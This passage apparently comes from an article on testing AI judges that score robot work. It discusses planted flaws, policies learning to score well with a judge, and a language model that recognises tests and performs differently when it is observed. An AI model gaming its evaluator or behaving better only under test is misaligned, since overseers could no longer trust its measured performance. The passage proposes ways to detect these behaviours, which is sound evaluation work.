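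A member of Leike's audience pointed out that an evaluator might detect signs of tampering instead of the planted flaw itself. Leike also noted that flaws made by people may be too easy to find. Either problem would make the evaluators look better than they are, so a low miss rate would be only mildly reassuring, though a rising one would be a serious warning.

Developers who use a judge's scores to train robots should repeat the test of the judge on recordings made after training. A judge that caught 95% of the old policy's failures may catch a much smaller share from a policy that learned to score well with it. Developers should also track success on each step as well as on whole tasks, since steady gains per step can precede a sudden jump in whole-task success.

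The most useful comparison for the transfer threshold is between the robots' performance in an announced test and on an ordinary working day. A company could have people inspect a random sample of finished jobs without changing anything the robots can detect beforehand. If a language model controls the robots, measuring how often it identifies a job as a possible test would also help. If that rate and the gap between test and everyday performance both rise from one model to the next, the laboratory results deserve less weight.

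O'Shei reports that RoboColosseum's partners plan to publish logs of every attempt, including the failures. He values the logs mainly because robots could learn from them how to recover. The logs would also give evaluators natural flaws to practise on, as long as someone inspects the shelf by hand and records which screw was loose.
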